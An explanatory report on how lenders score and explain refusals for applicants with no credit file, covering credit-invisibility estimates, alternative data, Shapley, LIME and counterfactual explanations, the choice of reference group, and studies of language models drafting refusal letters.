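# Explaining automated loan decisions to people with no credit history: methods, fairness and trust

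## Who has no credit history, and how lenders score them

Credit scoring estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, based mainly on their record of repaying earlier loans. People who have never borrowed, or who have borrowed only in another country, have no such record, and lenders have traditionally refused many of them for that reason alone. A growing number of lenders now score these applicants with machine-learning models (statistical models that a computer fits to large numbers of past cases) and with information unrelated to past borrowing. When such a model leads to a refusal, the lender often must give the applicant a reason, but it is not obvious what that reason should be. The traditional one, "insufficient credit history", leaves out the information the model used instead.

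### From repayment record to score

A credit bureau, or credit reference agency in Britain, is a company that collects reports from lenders about their customers. A typical file lists each loan or card account, its opening date, its balance and whether the customer paid on time each month. It also lists bankruptcies, debts that have gone to collectors, and inquiries, which are recorded when a lender looks up the file after an application. It normally leaves out income and savings, and it omits any loan that the lender did not report. Pay-later loans, which split a purchase into instalments, were for years the main example of unreported loans. According to CUNY's *Affirm's biggest competitor isn't other BNPL firms, it's your credit card* (2025), repaying them built no credit history, but Affirm, a large US pay-later company, now reports to the bureaus Experian and TransUnion.

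To build a score, a scoring company takes a large set of past borrowers, notes what each file held on some starting date, and checks who defaulted over the next year or two (usually defined as falling at least 90 days behind). It then fits a formula that predicts default from the earlier facts. In the classic version, logistic regression, each fact x about the borrower gets a weight w. The formula computes the weighted sum z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and converts it into a probability of default, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Newer models replace the weighted sum with something more flexible, such as hundreds of small decision trees, but still output a probability of default.

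The three-digit credit score is that p on a different scale. Suppose a lender sets 600 points to mean 30 good borrowers for every bad one, and each additional 20 points doubles those odds. A score of 600 means a default probability of 1 in 31, or 3.2%. At 620 it is 1 in 61, or 1.6%, and at 580 it is 1 in 16, or 6.3%. The lender picks a cut-off and refuses applicants below it.

For someone with no past loans, most of the x's in the formula are blank, so scoring companies set a minimum. The classic version of FICO, the most widely used US score, requires at least one account that is six months old and at least one that a lender has updated within the past six months. An applicant who barely meets this minimum gets a score, but a weak one. By a rough calculation, a record of eight monthly payments with none missed is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true 31% chance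 of missing any given month. Ten years of perfect payments lower that upper limit to about 2.5%. A real score does better than this because it also draws on how similar borrowers behaved, but the borrower's own record contributes very little.

### Four groups that are easy to confuse

A person is credit invisible when no credit bureau holds a file on them. For example, an engineer who moved from Bangalore to Chicago last month might have a salary, a smartphone and ten years of card payments in India. Bureaus do not routinely share files across borders, so she is credit invisible in the United States, even though she could complete an online loan application in minutes.

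A person is unscored when they have a credit file but it is too short or too old to produce a score. For example, a pensioner who paid off his last car loan six years ago and has lived on cash since is unscored because his file is too old. He isn't credit invisible, since he still has a file. If he has also never used the internet, he is digitally excluded, meaning he lacks the device, connection, online accounts or skills that digital lenders assume borrowers have.

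A thin file is a credit bureau file with too few entries to produce a reliable score. A nineteen-year-old whose only credit card has been open for eight months has a thin file, but she is not credit invisible and may well have a score. Digital exclusion can affect people with no credit problem. A shopkeeper with twenty years of bank loans on file but no smartphone will be approved at a branch but cannot apply through an app.

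The term "newcomer" cuts across these groups because it can mean an immigrant or a first-time borrower. Unlike a first-time borrower, an immigrant may have a long repayment record in another country. The unbanked, who have no bank account, are a separate category, although American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* notes that they often overlap with people who have no credit record or no score.

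The industry uses the term "thin file" inconsistently, which makes figures hard to compare. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) applies it to someone who has never had a card or a loan, and who may well have no file. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a data company, uses it for people in Britain for whom it finds two non-financial records and no credit bureau data.

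### How many people

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, now estimates that 13.5 million American adults, or 5.8%, were credit invisible in December 2010. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) gives this figure, which replaces the CFPB's incorrect 2015 estimate of 25.9 million, or 11%. The CFPB has withdrawn the earlier estimate, but it is still the best-known figure in this field, and lenders, vendors and journalists continue to repeat it.

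The mistake was in the sample of credit records. The CFPB's original data set left out every file that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The method estimates the number of credit invisible adults by subtracting the estimated number of credit records from the number of adults in the census, so it wrongly counted people with those files as having no record. The 2015 report also counted files containing only inquiries as credit records, which made the invisible share too low. Removing those files alone would have raised the share from 11% to 12%, but the missing files had an effect several times larger in the opposite direction.

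| Share of US adults | 2010, as first published | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Unscored, file too old | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Unscored, too little information | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Credit invisible | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

By December 2020, about 7 million people were credit invisible and another 25.3 million, or 9.8% of adults, were unscored. Measured consistently, the unscored share had fallen from 12.7% in 2010. American Banker mistakenly reported that this group had grown over the decade, because its account of the correction swapped the two versions of the 2010 unscored figure.

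The correction mostly moved people from one row to another. The total share of adults without a score in 2010 was 19.3% before the revision and 18.5% after it. In American Banker, Kelvin Chen of the Consumer Bankers Association compared credit invisibility to rare conditions such as a fear of flying and suggested case-by-case treatment instead of broad programmes. His reaction looks hasty because, although he has a point about the 7 million credit-invisible adults, some 32 million adults had no score in 2020. Jennifer Tescher of the Financial Health Network drew the more useful conclusion in the same article, that people with a file but no score now deserve more of the attention. The difference also matters for explanations, because a lender can tell an unscored applicant what is in the file and what is missing, but a credit-invisible applicant has no file to discuss.

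There are also reasons to be cautious about the new figures. The 7 million is a small difference between two very large numbers, so an error of just 1% in the count of credit records would shift it by about 2.5 million. The data are six years old. Kambara's paper has no breakdown by age, race or place, so readers must rely on earlier CFPB studies to learn which Americans are credit invisible.

No comparable worldwide count exists. The closest is the Global Findex, the World Bank's survey of how adults save, borrow and pay, which counts financial accounts rather than credit files. According to the World Bank's *Mobile-phone technology powers saving surge in developing economies* (2025), nearly 80% of adults now have an account and 1.3 billion do not. About 900 million of those without an account own a mobile phone, including 530 million who own a smartphone. The remaining 400 million or so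 have neither an account nor a phone, so no digital lender can easily reach them. In India, the survey found that 90% of adults have an account but only 65% own a mobile phone, so at least a quarter have an account and no phone of their own.

Having an account also does not mean having a loan. In low- and middle-income countries, 24% of adults borrowed from a formal lender, according to LHoFT's *Global Findex Database 2025*, a summary by a Luxembourg financial-technology centre. The World Bank's *Global Findex 2025 figure list* shows that women, poor adults and rural residents were less likely to do so than men, richer adults and city dwellers.

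The figures for Britain come from undated marketing material by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which counts over 637,000 credit invisibles and 7.1 million "financially excluded" people, the latter about one adult in seven. The company sells the alternative data it recommends as the remedy, so it benefits from a high count. Its definition of invisible is stricter than the CFPB's, because people must lack a current account as well as any useful credit footprint. Its databases cover about 95% of people aged 16 and over, so people with no records anywhere are likely to be in the missing 5%.

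### Data other than past loans

Alternative data is information, other than records of past borrowing, that a lender uses to predict repayment. Lenders get the main kinds in different ways, and applicants are more aware of some than of others.

- Bank transactions: the applicant logs in to their bank through a connecting service such as Plaid and agrees to share several months of entries. The lender then receives balances, deposits and payments directly from the account.
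- Rent, utility and telephone bills: some landlords and utility companies report payments to a bureau or a specialist agency, from which lenders buy the record. Otherwise the lender can pick the same payments out of the applicant's bank transactions.
- Payroll records: the applicant uploads payslips or lets the lender connect to the employer's payroll provider. Either way the lender learns the wage, the employer and how long the job has lasted.
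- Phone and mobile-money use: a phone company that offers payments already holds its customers' top-ups and transfers, and can use them for its own loans or share them with a partner bank. A lender with an app can instead ask, at installation, for permission to read data on the handset.
- Online behaviour: any website automatically receives a visitor's device type, browser and time of visit. A lender that works with online shops can add what the person bought.
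- Education and occupation: the application form asks for them. The lender may check the answers against the registers of universities or professional bodies.
- Public records: data companies compile property registers, company directorships and postcode statistics. Lenders buy the result, often without any contact with the applicant.

Most models use summaries of these records rather than the raw data. According to International Banker, lenders usually reduce twelve months of bank activity to a few quantities: average income, how much it fluctuates, regular commitments, how often the account is overdrawn, and what is left each month after essentials. The model then compares this combination with the records of earlier borrowers who are known to have repaid or defaulted. A self-employed applicant with uneven income and a steady cash reserve might do well under this method but badly under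 a rule that favours fixed salaries.

Bank data is becoming routine for at least some lenders. PYMNTS's *Lenders Find Creditworthy Borrowers Hiding in the Data* (2026) reports that one US lender, Personify, now collects it from more than 90% of applicants and loses few customers as a result. In the same article, Plaid claims that the score it sells predicts 25% better than credit data alone. Lending records would be needed to show whether such gains lead to more loans for people without a credit file.

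### The scale of use today

Affirm is a good example of current US practice. It had over 24 million active users in September 2025, who spent $10.8 billion through it in one quarter, according to CUNY's *Affirm sales rise as more shoppers use buy now, pay later* (2025). Affirm makes a new decision at each purchase, and its investor material lists three inputs: credit bureau data, the customer's history with Affirm, and transaction details such as the amount. Since January 2026 it has also been adding balances and cash-flow trends for customers who link a bank account.

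In September 2026 Affirm replaced the model behind these decisions. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can't See* (2026) describes the new model as a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, which processes events as a sequence. Ordinary scores are based on summaries, such as the number of missed payments. PYMNTS's *Affirm Bets on Where Borrowers Are Headed* (2026) gives the example of two people who have missed the same number of payments. One had a bad year and has paid on time since, while the other is just starting to have trouble. The number of missed payments doesn't distinguish them, but a model that uses the order and timing of events can. PYMNTS reports that Affirm now approves some customers its older models would have declined, including people with no FICO score.

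However, not everyone without a FICO score is credit invisible. A model that uses the sequence of events in a credit history needs some events, so it could help the unscored pensioner with an old file more than the newly arrived engineer with none. For the engineer, Affirm would have to rely on the purchase itself and a linked bank account. The change also makes decisions harder to explain, since "too many missed payments" is a poor explanation for a decision that depended on when those payments were missed.

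Kenya's central bank began licensing digital lenders after public complaints about high costs, unethical debt collection and abuse of personal information. The number of licensed firms was 252 in July (Central Bank of Kenya, *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers*, 2026) and 281 by 1 October (Capital FM Kenya, *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281*, 2026). Many of these firms lend through USSD text menus, which work on the most basic phones, so people without a smartphone may still be able to borrow.

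The central bank said in its July statement that licensed lenders "had granted 8.37 million loans", worth KSh150.56 billion, as of May 2026, or about KSh18,000 ($138) a loan. These are probably the loans still outstanding, although "had granted" suggests every loan ever made. The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026) put outstanding digital loans in June 2026 at KSh153.8 billion, almost the same as the central bank's figure for May. Capital FM Kenya's *CBK: Digital loans nearly double to Sh110.1bn in 2025* (2026) put the loans that these lenders held in 2025 at KSh110.1 billion.

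Kevin Mutiso, who chairs the digital lenders' association, argued in allAfrica's *AI Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026) that no credit officer read 8.37 million applications and that models made the decisions. He is surely right on the basic point, since nobody can afford to pay an officer to study a $138 loan, but he doesn't say how many lenders use machine learning and how many use a simple scorecard. If models did make these decisions, the number of automated decisions is much larger than 8.37 million, because short loans turn over several times a year and the count excludes refusals. Mutiso also recalls that when lenders scored people without explaining their decisions, bureaus blacklisted millions of Kenyans over mobile loans, many of them under KSh500 (about $4).

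### Reasons, proxies and the people who need them

In lending, an explanation is an account of why a particular decision was made, in terms its reader can follow. It can take several forms. A reason code is a short standard phrase, such as "insufficient credit history". US lenders use these phrases in adverse action notices, the statements of reasons they must by law give to applicants they refuse. A feature attribution divides the model's score among the inputs that produced it. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision. Analogous-profile matching identifies past borrowers who resemble the applicant and shows whether they repaid.

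Explanations matter partly because they can expose unfair treatment. A protected trait is a characteristic that lenders cannot legally hold against an applicant, such as race, sex, religion or national origin. A proxy is permitted data that carries much the same information. For example, a phone's language setting can indicate where its owner was born. Proxy discrimination is unequal treatment that occurs because a proxy stands in for a protected trait.

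Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of the lender's intent. Suppose a lender requires twelve months of domestic bank records and then approves 60% of native-born applicants and 42% of immigrants. The adverse impact ratio is the second rate divided by the first, or 0.70.

A good explanation depends on who is reading it. For example, an applicant who was refused because her monthly deposits fell needs to know that reason, so that she can correct an error or reapply when her income recovers. Mutiso asks for roughly this in Kenya: a plain-language reason for every automated refusal, a way to correct the data and human review on request.

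Loan officers, where there are any, have to decide whether to follow the model or overrule it. They need to see which input affected the score most, and by how much, because they may know something the model's inputs leave out, such as that the applicant is on maternity leave and returns to work next month.

A regulator wants to know whether falling deposits lead to refusals for new mothers in general, and whether those women would have repaid. To answer this, she needs records of thousands of decisions and the error rates for each group of customers, which a letter to a single applicant does not contain.

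## Calculating the reasons for a refusal when the credit file is empty

To explain a refusal, a lender has to identify which facts about the applicant produced the score. This takes a few subtractions with a simple model, but a complex model requires a separate explanation method, and different methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. An empty credit file makes this harder because the most important fact about the applicant may be the missing credit history.

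The running example is an invented lender whose model uses three facts. Having no credit file adds 1.2 to the log-odds of default (the weighted sum z described earlier), each overdraft in the past year adds 0.25, and each $100 of average bank balance subtracts 0.3. One applicant has no file, three overdrafts and an average balance of $150. Her total, without the constant that all applicants share, is 1.2 + 0.75 − 0.45 = 1.5. The lender refuses anyone whose total is above 0.9, so it refuses her.

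### Scorecards and other readable models

A scorecard expresses such a model in points, so anyone who has the scorecard can check the result by hand. On the earlier scale, where 20 points double the odds of repayment, one unit of log-odds equals 20/ln 2, or about 29 points. The applicant loses 35 points for having no file and 22 for her overdrafts, and gains 13 for her balance.

To build a credit scorecard, a lender divides each characteristic into bands and measures how strongly each band is associated with repayment. The usual measure is weight of evidence. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) defines it as ln[(g/G)/(b/B)], where g and b are the numbers of borrowers in the band who repaid and defaulted, and G and B are the totals across all bands. If 8% of the borrowers who repaid had no file, compared with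 20% of those who defaulted, the weight of evidence for "no file" is ln(0.08/0.20) = −0.92. A logistic regression then gives each characteristic a coefficient that allows for its overlap with the others. The lender attaches a reason code to each characteristic, ranks the characteristics by how many points the applicant lost against a benchmark, and prints the highest-ranked codes.

Readable models can be more flexible than this. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents one built on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines, which FICO had released for a competition. For each characteristic, the model adds risk points in steps. For example, an applicant whose bureau risk estimate is 33 falls below the thresholds of 64, 71, 76 and 81, and so gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 points. Everyone who has an estimate also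 gets −1.094, which brings this applicant's total to 1.799. An applicant with an estimate of 78 falls below only the last threshold and gets a total of −0.326. The points for falling below a threshold are never negative, so a better estimate can never make an applicant look riskier. The model adds up the points within groups of related characteristics and then combines the groups, and a reader can follow the whole calculation on one screen.

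### Shapley values

The reasons for a refusal are easy to find in an additive model, where each characteristic contributes separately. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, gives the contribution of characteristic k as bₖ(xₖ − rₖ), which is the characteristic's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and a reference value.

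The invented lender might use the average of all its applicants as the reference. Suppose 10% of applicants have no file, and the average applicant has one overdraft and a balance of $400. The missing file then contributes 1.2 × (1 − 0.10) = 1.08, the overdrafts 0.25 × (3 − 1) = 0.50 and the balance −0.3 × (1.5 − 4) = 0.75. These add up to 2.33, the difference between her score and the average applicant's. The missing file contributes the most, so the main reason for the refusal is "no credit history".

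Models made of decision trees are rarely additive, because the effect of one fact can depend on another. Suppose a different invented model adds 0.6 for having no file, 0.4 for overdrafts, and 1.6 for both together. The missing file contributes 0.6 if it is counted first, but 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 if it is counted after the overdrafts. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game, is the average contribution over all possible orders. The missing file gets 0.9 and the overdrafts get 0.7, which again add up to the total.

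With K characteristics the formula is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of characteristics that leaves out k. The term v(S) is the model's score for a mixed record, which has the applicant's values for the characteristics in S and the reference values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before k. For an additive model, the sum reduces to the coefficient of k times the gap between the applicant's value and the reference value.

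With K characteristics, the calculation needs a score for each of the 2^K possible mixtures of the applicant's values and the reference person's. Six characteristics require 64 runs of the model and 24 require nearly 17 million, so SHAP, the common software package, uses shortcuts and sampling. SHAP also usually averages over many reference people instead of using one.

The contributions always add up, but they can still explain the decision poorly. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, fitted a combination of tree models and neural networks to a public set of 32,581 loan applications. One input was a loan grade from A to G, which already reflected the applicant's credit history. In the SHAP results, the grade ranked second of 17 inputs and a previous default ranked sixteenth. A letter based on these results would leave out previous defaults, even though they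 had affected the grade. A newcomer's letter could likewise leave out the empty credit file if the lender's internal grade already reflected it.

### Local surrogate models

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the complex model with a simple one that holds only in the neighbourhood of a single applicant. The software makes many slightly altered copies of her application, runs each through the complex model f, and fits a short weighted sum g to the results. It chooses the g that minimises

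Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g),

where z is an altered copy and Ω is a penalty for using many characteristics. The weight π(z) = exp(−‖z − x‖²/σ²) is close to 1 for copies that resemble the applicant x and falls towards zero for those that don't. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

These coefficients are slopes, so they measure how sensitive the score is to each input but not what held the applicant back. For the invented lender, LIME would find roughly 0.25 per overdraft whether she had three overdrafts or none. Nair and colleagues object that such a local approximation fails when the refused applicant and the approved ones are far apart. This is normal for someone with no file, because the most similar borrower who was comfortably approved may have ten years of accounts. It is also unclear what a slightly altered copy of an empty file would be. If the copy has a file, the software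 must make up the accounts in it, and the explanation then depends on how it does so.

In Pratama and Tseng's data, eight of the ten most important inputs were the same under SHAP and LIME, but their order was largely different. Owning a home outright ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. A lender that lists only a few reasons in its refusal letters could therefore give the same applicant different reasons depending on which method it uses.

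### Counterfactual explanations

To find a counterfactual explanation, the lender looks for the altered application x′ that minimises

cost(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ c and x′ ∈ A(x),

where c is the cut-off and A(x) is the set of changes that the applicant could actually make. The cost is often the sum of the changes, each divided by how much that characteristic usually varies, so that one overdraft and one dollar don't count the same.

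The invented applicant has to bring her total down from 1.5 to 0.9. Having no overdrafts would lower it to 0.75, and raising her balance by $200 would lower it to exactly 0.9. Cutting the overdrafts to one and adding $40 to her balance would also work. Which of these changes counts as smallest depends on the formula used to measure them, and a formula based on typical variation across all customers may treat $200 as trivial when for her it is not. If the model counts overdrafts over twelve months, her latest one stays in the count for a year, however careful she is from now on.

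The set A(x) matters most for people with no history. Without it, the smallest change that would get her approved may be to acquire a credit file, which would lower her total to 0.3. But another lender would have to approve her first, and a real model would probably penalise a month-old file. In *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features*, Denknalbant, Sezdi and Kutlu (2026) ran a counterfactual search on a model for people without bureau files. They used DiCE, which returns several alternatives at once and favours those that are close to the original, change few things and differ from one another. The inputs include the applicant's phone model and its purchase date. Unless the lender rules it out, a search over such inputs can recommend a newer phone, which would improve her score but leave her with less money to repay the loan.

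Feature attributions have the same weakness, since they rank facts by their effect on the score, regardless of whether anyone can change them. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) calls the result "reasons without recourse" and reports that standard methods in consumer finance highlight characteristics that applicants cannot change, or that would not reverse the decision if changed. It proposes measuring, for each characteristic, the chance that a randomly chosen feasible change to it leads to approval. The invented applicant could have had two overdrafts, one or none, and only none would have led to approval, so overdrafts score one in three. If she has no way to get a file, "no credit history" scores zero, although it was the main reason in the comparison with all applicants.

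Nair and colleagues caution that a lender estimates its approval boundary from data, so the boundary has a margin of error. An applicant who makes exactly the change recommended in the letter may still be refused after the next model update. A sensible lender would recommend a change large enough to put the applicant well inside the boundary.

### How a model represents a missing file

A model needs a value in every field, including the fields for accounts that never existed. Lenders fill these fields in several ways, and each affects the explanation differently.

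One option is to mark missing values with special codes, as the FICO competition data do with −7, −8 and −9 for three different reasons a value can be missing. Chen and colleagues gave these codes their own indicators. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) treats −7 and −8 as ordinary numbers in its decision trees and does not test the alternatives. A tree that splits on whether someone's last missed payment was less than six months ago will then group applicants coded −7 with people who missed a payment last month, because −7 is less than 6, unless a later branch separates them. The attribution can therefore list a recent missed payment as a reason for refusing someone who has never had a payment due.

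Imputation replaces a missing value with a plausible one. Kanziga and colleagues use the median or the most common value, while Pratama and Tseng copied from the five most similar records. This is reasonable when an applicant has forgotten to state how long she has been in her job. Filling a whole credit file with medians, however, gives her an ordinary borrower's history, so both the score and the explanation are based on a history she doesn't have. If the explanation also uses medians as its reference, every part of that history contributes exactly zero.

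A "no file" indicator is the most honest choice because it records the absence of a file directly. But if the lender splits it into several indicators, the missing file can drop off the list of reasons. Suppose the invented lender replaces its single indicator with six, for missing account age, missing card balance and so on, each adding 0.2. The applicant's score doesn't change. When she is compared with all applicants, though, each indicator contributes only 0.18, so the letter would lead with her balance (0.75) and her overdrafts (0.50). The lender can avoid this by grouping related fields before dividing up the score, as Sudjianto and Burakov do with credit limit, balance and the share of the limit in use.

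A lender can also build a separate model for applicants without a credit file. All of these applicants lack a credit history, so that lack cannot explain why the model scores one of them lower than another.

Researchers often avoid the problem by excluding people with no credit history. For example, Sudjianto and Burakov removed the 557 records with no bureau information from the FICO data before testing their method on it.

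### The comparison group decides the reason

To show the effect of the choice of reference, the table repeats the invented applicant's calculation and adds a second one, which compares her only with other applicants who have no credit file. On average, those applicants have 0.8 overdrafts and a balance of $250.

| | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Contribution | Average, no-file applicants | Contribution |
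|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No file | Yes | 10% | **1.08** | 100% | 0 |
| Overdrafts | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 | **0.55** |
| Average balance | $150 | $400 | 0.75 | $250 | 0.30 |
| Total gap | | | 2.33 | | 0.85 |

The main reason changes from "no credit history" to overdrafts, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both reasons are faithful, but they explain different comparisons. "No credit history" explains why she scored worse than applicants in general. The overdrafts explain why the lender refused her when it would approve someone with the no-file group's average figures (a total of 0.65).

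The comparison with other no-file applicants is clearly more useful for her own letter, because she can act on the overdrafts but can do little soon about having no credit history, which she knew about before she applied. However, a lender that gave only this answer would hide that its model adds 1.2 for having no file, which more than triples the odds of default it assigns to every newcomer. A regulator would want that figure first. In the best letter, the lender would tell her both that the lack of a file counted heavily against her and that the overdrafts made the difference among people in the same position.

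Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use reference values at or near the best possible. If the reference is a customer with a credit file, no overdrafts and $1,000 in the bank, the invented applicant's main reason for refusal becomes her low balance, at 2.55. The same refusal therefore has three different main reasons, depending on the reference, and all three are arithmetically correct.

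Sudjianto and Burakov used a simulation with a known risk formula to measure how often the main reason for a refusal changes with the comparison group. They compared refused applicants with a random sample of people who had narrowly passed, and then with the narrowly passing people whom the model treated as most similar. The main reason changed for 32% of the refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%. In the most extreme case, an applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of her credit limit. The random sample was also using 53% on average, so the main reason was the overdue account. The people in the similar group all had late payments too but used only 27% of their limits, so the main reason became her heavy borrowing.

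These are simulated people with credit histories, so the 32% is no estimate for newcomers. 

Having no file is a much bigger difference between applicants than a few late payments, so the choice of reference probably matters more for newcomers than it did in the simulation. FinRegLab's *AI FAQS*, a guide from a US research centre on financial technology, says that in general the reference can matter as much as the explanation method. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), US rules require the stated reasons to relate to factors the lender actually scored, but all three of the invented applicant's leading reasons would meet that condition.

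### Readable models or better predictions

A lender could avoid the many choices involved in explaining a complex model by using one that needs no separate explanation. Chen and colleagues argue for this and give an example of what can otherwise go wrong. A consumer looking up her credit score may be praised for using little credit but also warned that she has a "thin file" with fewer than five accounts, so she can't tell whether to borrow more or less. Both messages may be accurate, but she would need the full formula to see how the two effects balance.

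One argument for complex models is that they predict better and so lead to fewer wrongful refusals. Pratama and Tseng's results appear at first to support this. Their combined model had an AUC of 0.954, against 0.866 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) Among 5,095 good borrowers in the test, the combined model wrongly flagged 40 and the logistic regression wrongly flagged 570.

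That comparison overstates how much accuracy a readable model loses, because plain logistic regression is a weak baseline. It lacks the bands of a proper scorecard and the step functions of Chen and colleagues' model, which they believe need not be less accurate than a black box. Extra complexity also brings diminishing returns. Pratama and Tseng's elaborate system caught six more defaults out of 1,422 than an ordinary random forest, which averages many decision trees.

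Ye and Chen (2025), in *Unlocking the Black Box*, claim that SHAP and LIME make a neural network as explainable as a simple model. They tested this on loans from Prosper, a US lending platform, where the neural network predicted best. But they concede that they did not measure how stable or faithful the explanations were, and their claim depends on both.

### A hybrid model for people with little history

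Kanziga and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both approaches. Their model starts with a logistic scorecard and then adds a correction from boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each reduce the errors of the ones before. The correction gets more weight when the scorecard is unsure, meaning when its probability is near 50%. For each person they calculate what share of the prediction comes from the scorecard:

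ρ = p / (p + |correction|),

where p is the scorecard's probability. They label a prediction fully interpretable if ρ is at least 0.9 and "ML-driven" if it is below 0.7.

The study used two public datasets. One covers 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, some of whom defaulted. The other is a 2016–2018 survey of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The table gives the AUC of each model.

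| | Taiwan | East Africa | East Africa, "thin-file" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard alone | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.782 |
| Boosted trees alone | 0.775 | 0.873 | 0.856 |
| Hybrid | 0.776 | 0.869 | 0.840 |

The hybrid performs about as well as the boosted trees and better than the scorecard, apparently by the widest margin among people with thin files. The evidence for that wider margin is weak. The survey contains no credit files, so the "thin-file" group consists of people with little education, no mobile phone or no formal job. Only about 37 of its 1,559 members (2.4%) were positive cases, and the three models' confidence intervals overlap widely.

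A bigger problem is that in the East African data the model predicts whether someone has a bank account, because the survey has no information on loans. Kanziga and colleagues defend this as a stand-in for a lender's decision about whom to consider at all, but acknowledge that the results don't apply to default. The Taiwanese data record defaults, but everyone in them already had a credit card. Neither dataset shows how well the hybrid predicts repayment by people with no credit history.

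Kanziga and colleagues tested whether some groups get opaque predictions more often than others. In East Africa, 66% of rural respondents fell in the ML-driven category, compared with 48% of urban ones. So did 68% of people with primary schooling or less, compared with 36% of the better educated, and 70% of Ugandans, compared with 48% of Kenyans. The shares for men and women did not differ. They conclude that disadvantaged borrowers would be less likely to get a clear explanation.

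Part of this gap may come from how ρ is calculated. If the scorecard gives someone a 5% chance of having an account, with a correction of 3 points, her ρ is 0.05/0.08 = 0.63 and her prediction counts as opaque. If the model instead predicted the chance of *not* having an account, she would start at 95% and her ρ would be 0.97, which counts as fully interpretable. Kanziga and colleagues mention that ρ depends on which outcome the model predicts, but still treat the gaps as a structural feature of the framework. In a model of default, the groups with the highest predicted risk might well get the most interpretable predictions, as the riskiest card holders did in Taiwan. The audit is worth repeating on real loans, preferably with a measure that gives the same result whichever outcome the model predicts.

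Other work on people without credit files relies even less on data from real borrowers. Denknalbant and colleagues report that adding phone, shopping and rent data raised one model's AUC from 0.952 to 0.965, but the 100,000 Istanbul residents in their dataset are synthetic. The researchers generated them from public statistics with the help of a language model. They also wrote seven rules to decide who defaulted, using facts such as how often a person replaces their phone, and the scoring model relearned those rules.

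### Language models as writers of explanations

Most applicants can't understand a list of contributions in log-odds, so some researchers have tried using a language model to turn it into prose. How well this works depends mainly on whether the language model is given the reasons or has to infer them.

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested three language models on loans from LendingClub, a US platform. When given the ranking of reasons, the models copied it correctly in all but one of 3,000 attempts. When given only the applicant's data and the predicted risk, they named between 6% and 23% of the true top four reasons. Picking four of the 24 characteristics at random would get 17%. Adding two worked examples raised the best result to 52%.

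The models in this test, such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current, but a stronger model also couldn't deduce the weights of a lender's formula from one applicant's details. A current model with access to the scoring system could run the Shapley calculation itself, which Geng and colleagues did not try.

Copying a list is also easier than writing a letter. Pratama and Tseng gave a small, old model (Microsoft's phi-2) the main factors behind one refusal and asked for two or three sentences. The applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount. The model's explanation attributed the refusal to his age, his income and his plan to start a business, all of which had lowered his risk score, and left out the size of the loan, by far the main reason. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives rates from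 several datasets, including German credit records. Two small models correctly identified whether a factor counted for or against the person only 71% to 76% of the time, and in 86% of the errors they presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. When nothing in the data seemed to justify the outcome, they sometimes made up a reason. The small models' accuracy also differed between social groups in ways not seen with the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1.

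Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks before a letter goes out. The letter must name only factors the lender supplied, say correctly whether each one helped or hurt the application, and include the main factor. If the letter fails, the lender sends a standard template instead. These checks need few resources and would have stopped the faulty letter, but they can't detect true advice that is of no use to the applicant.

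*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) used 20 language models and the rules for US public benefits and computer access to study how a true reason for refusal can still mislead an applicant. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too much in savings and also owned a home, either of which was enough to disqualify them. The model correctly cited the savings, but a family that spent them down and reapplied would be refused again because of the house. An explanation only helps if it covers at least one changeable fact in every independent ground for refusal, and checking whether the stated reason was true predicted no better than chance whether an explanation did this. The most capable models gave workable explanations in 92% to 99% of cases with several grounds, while the weakest did so in 23%. Lenders also use fixed rules alongside their scores, such as a minimum income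 or a minimum time at an address, so a newcomer could easily fix the stated problem and be refused again under another rule.

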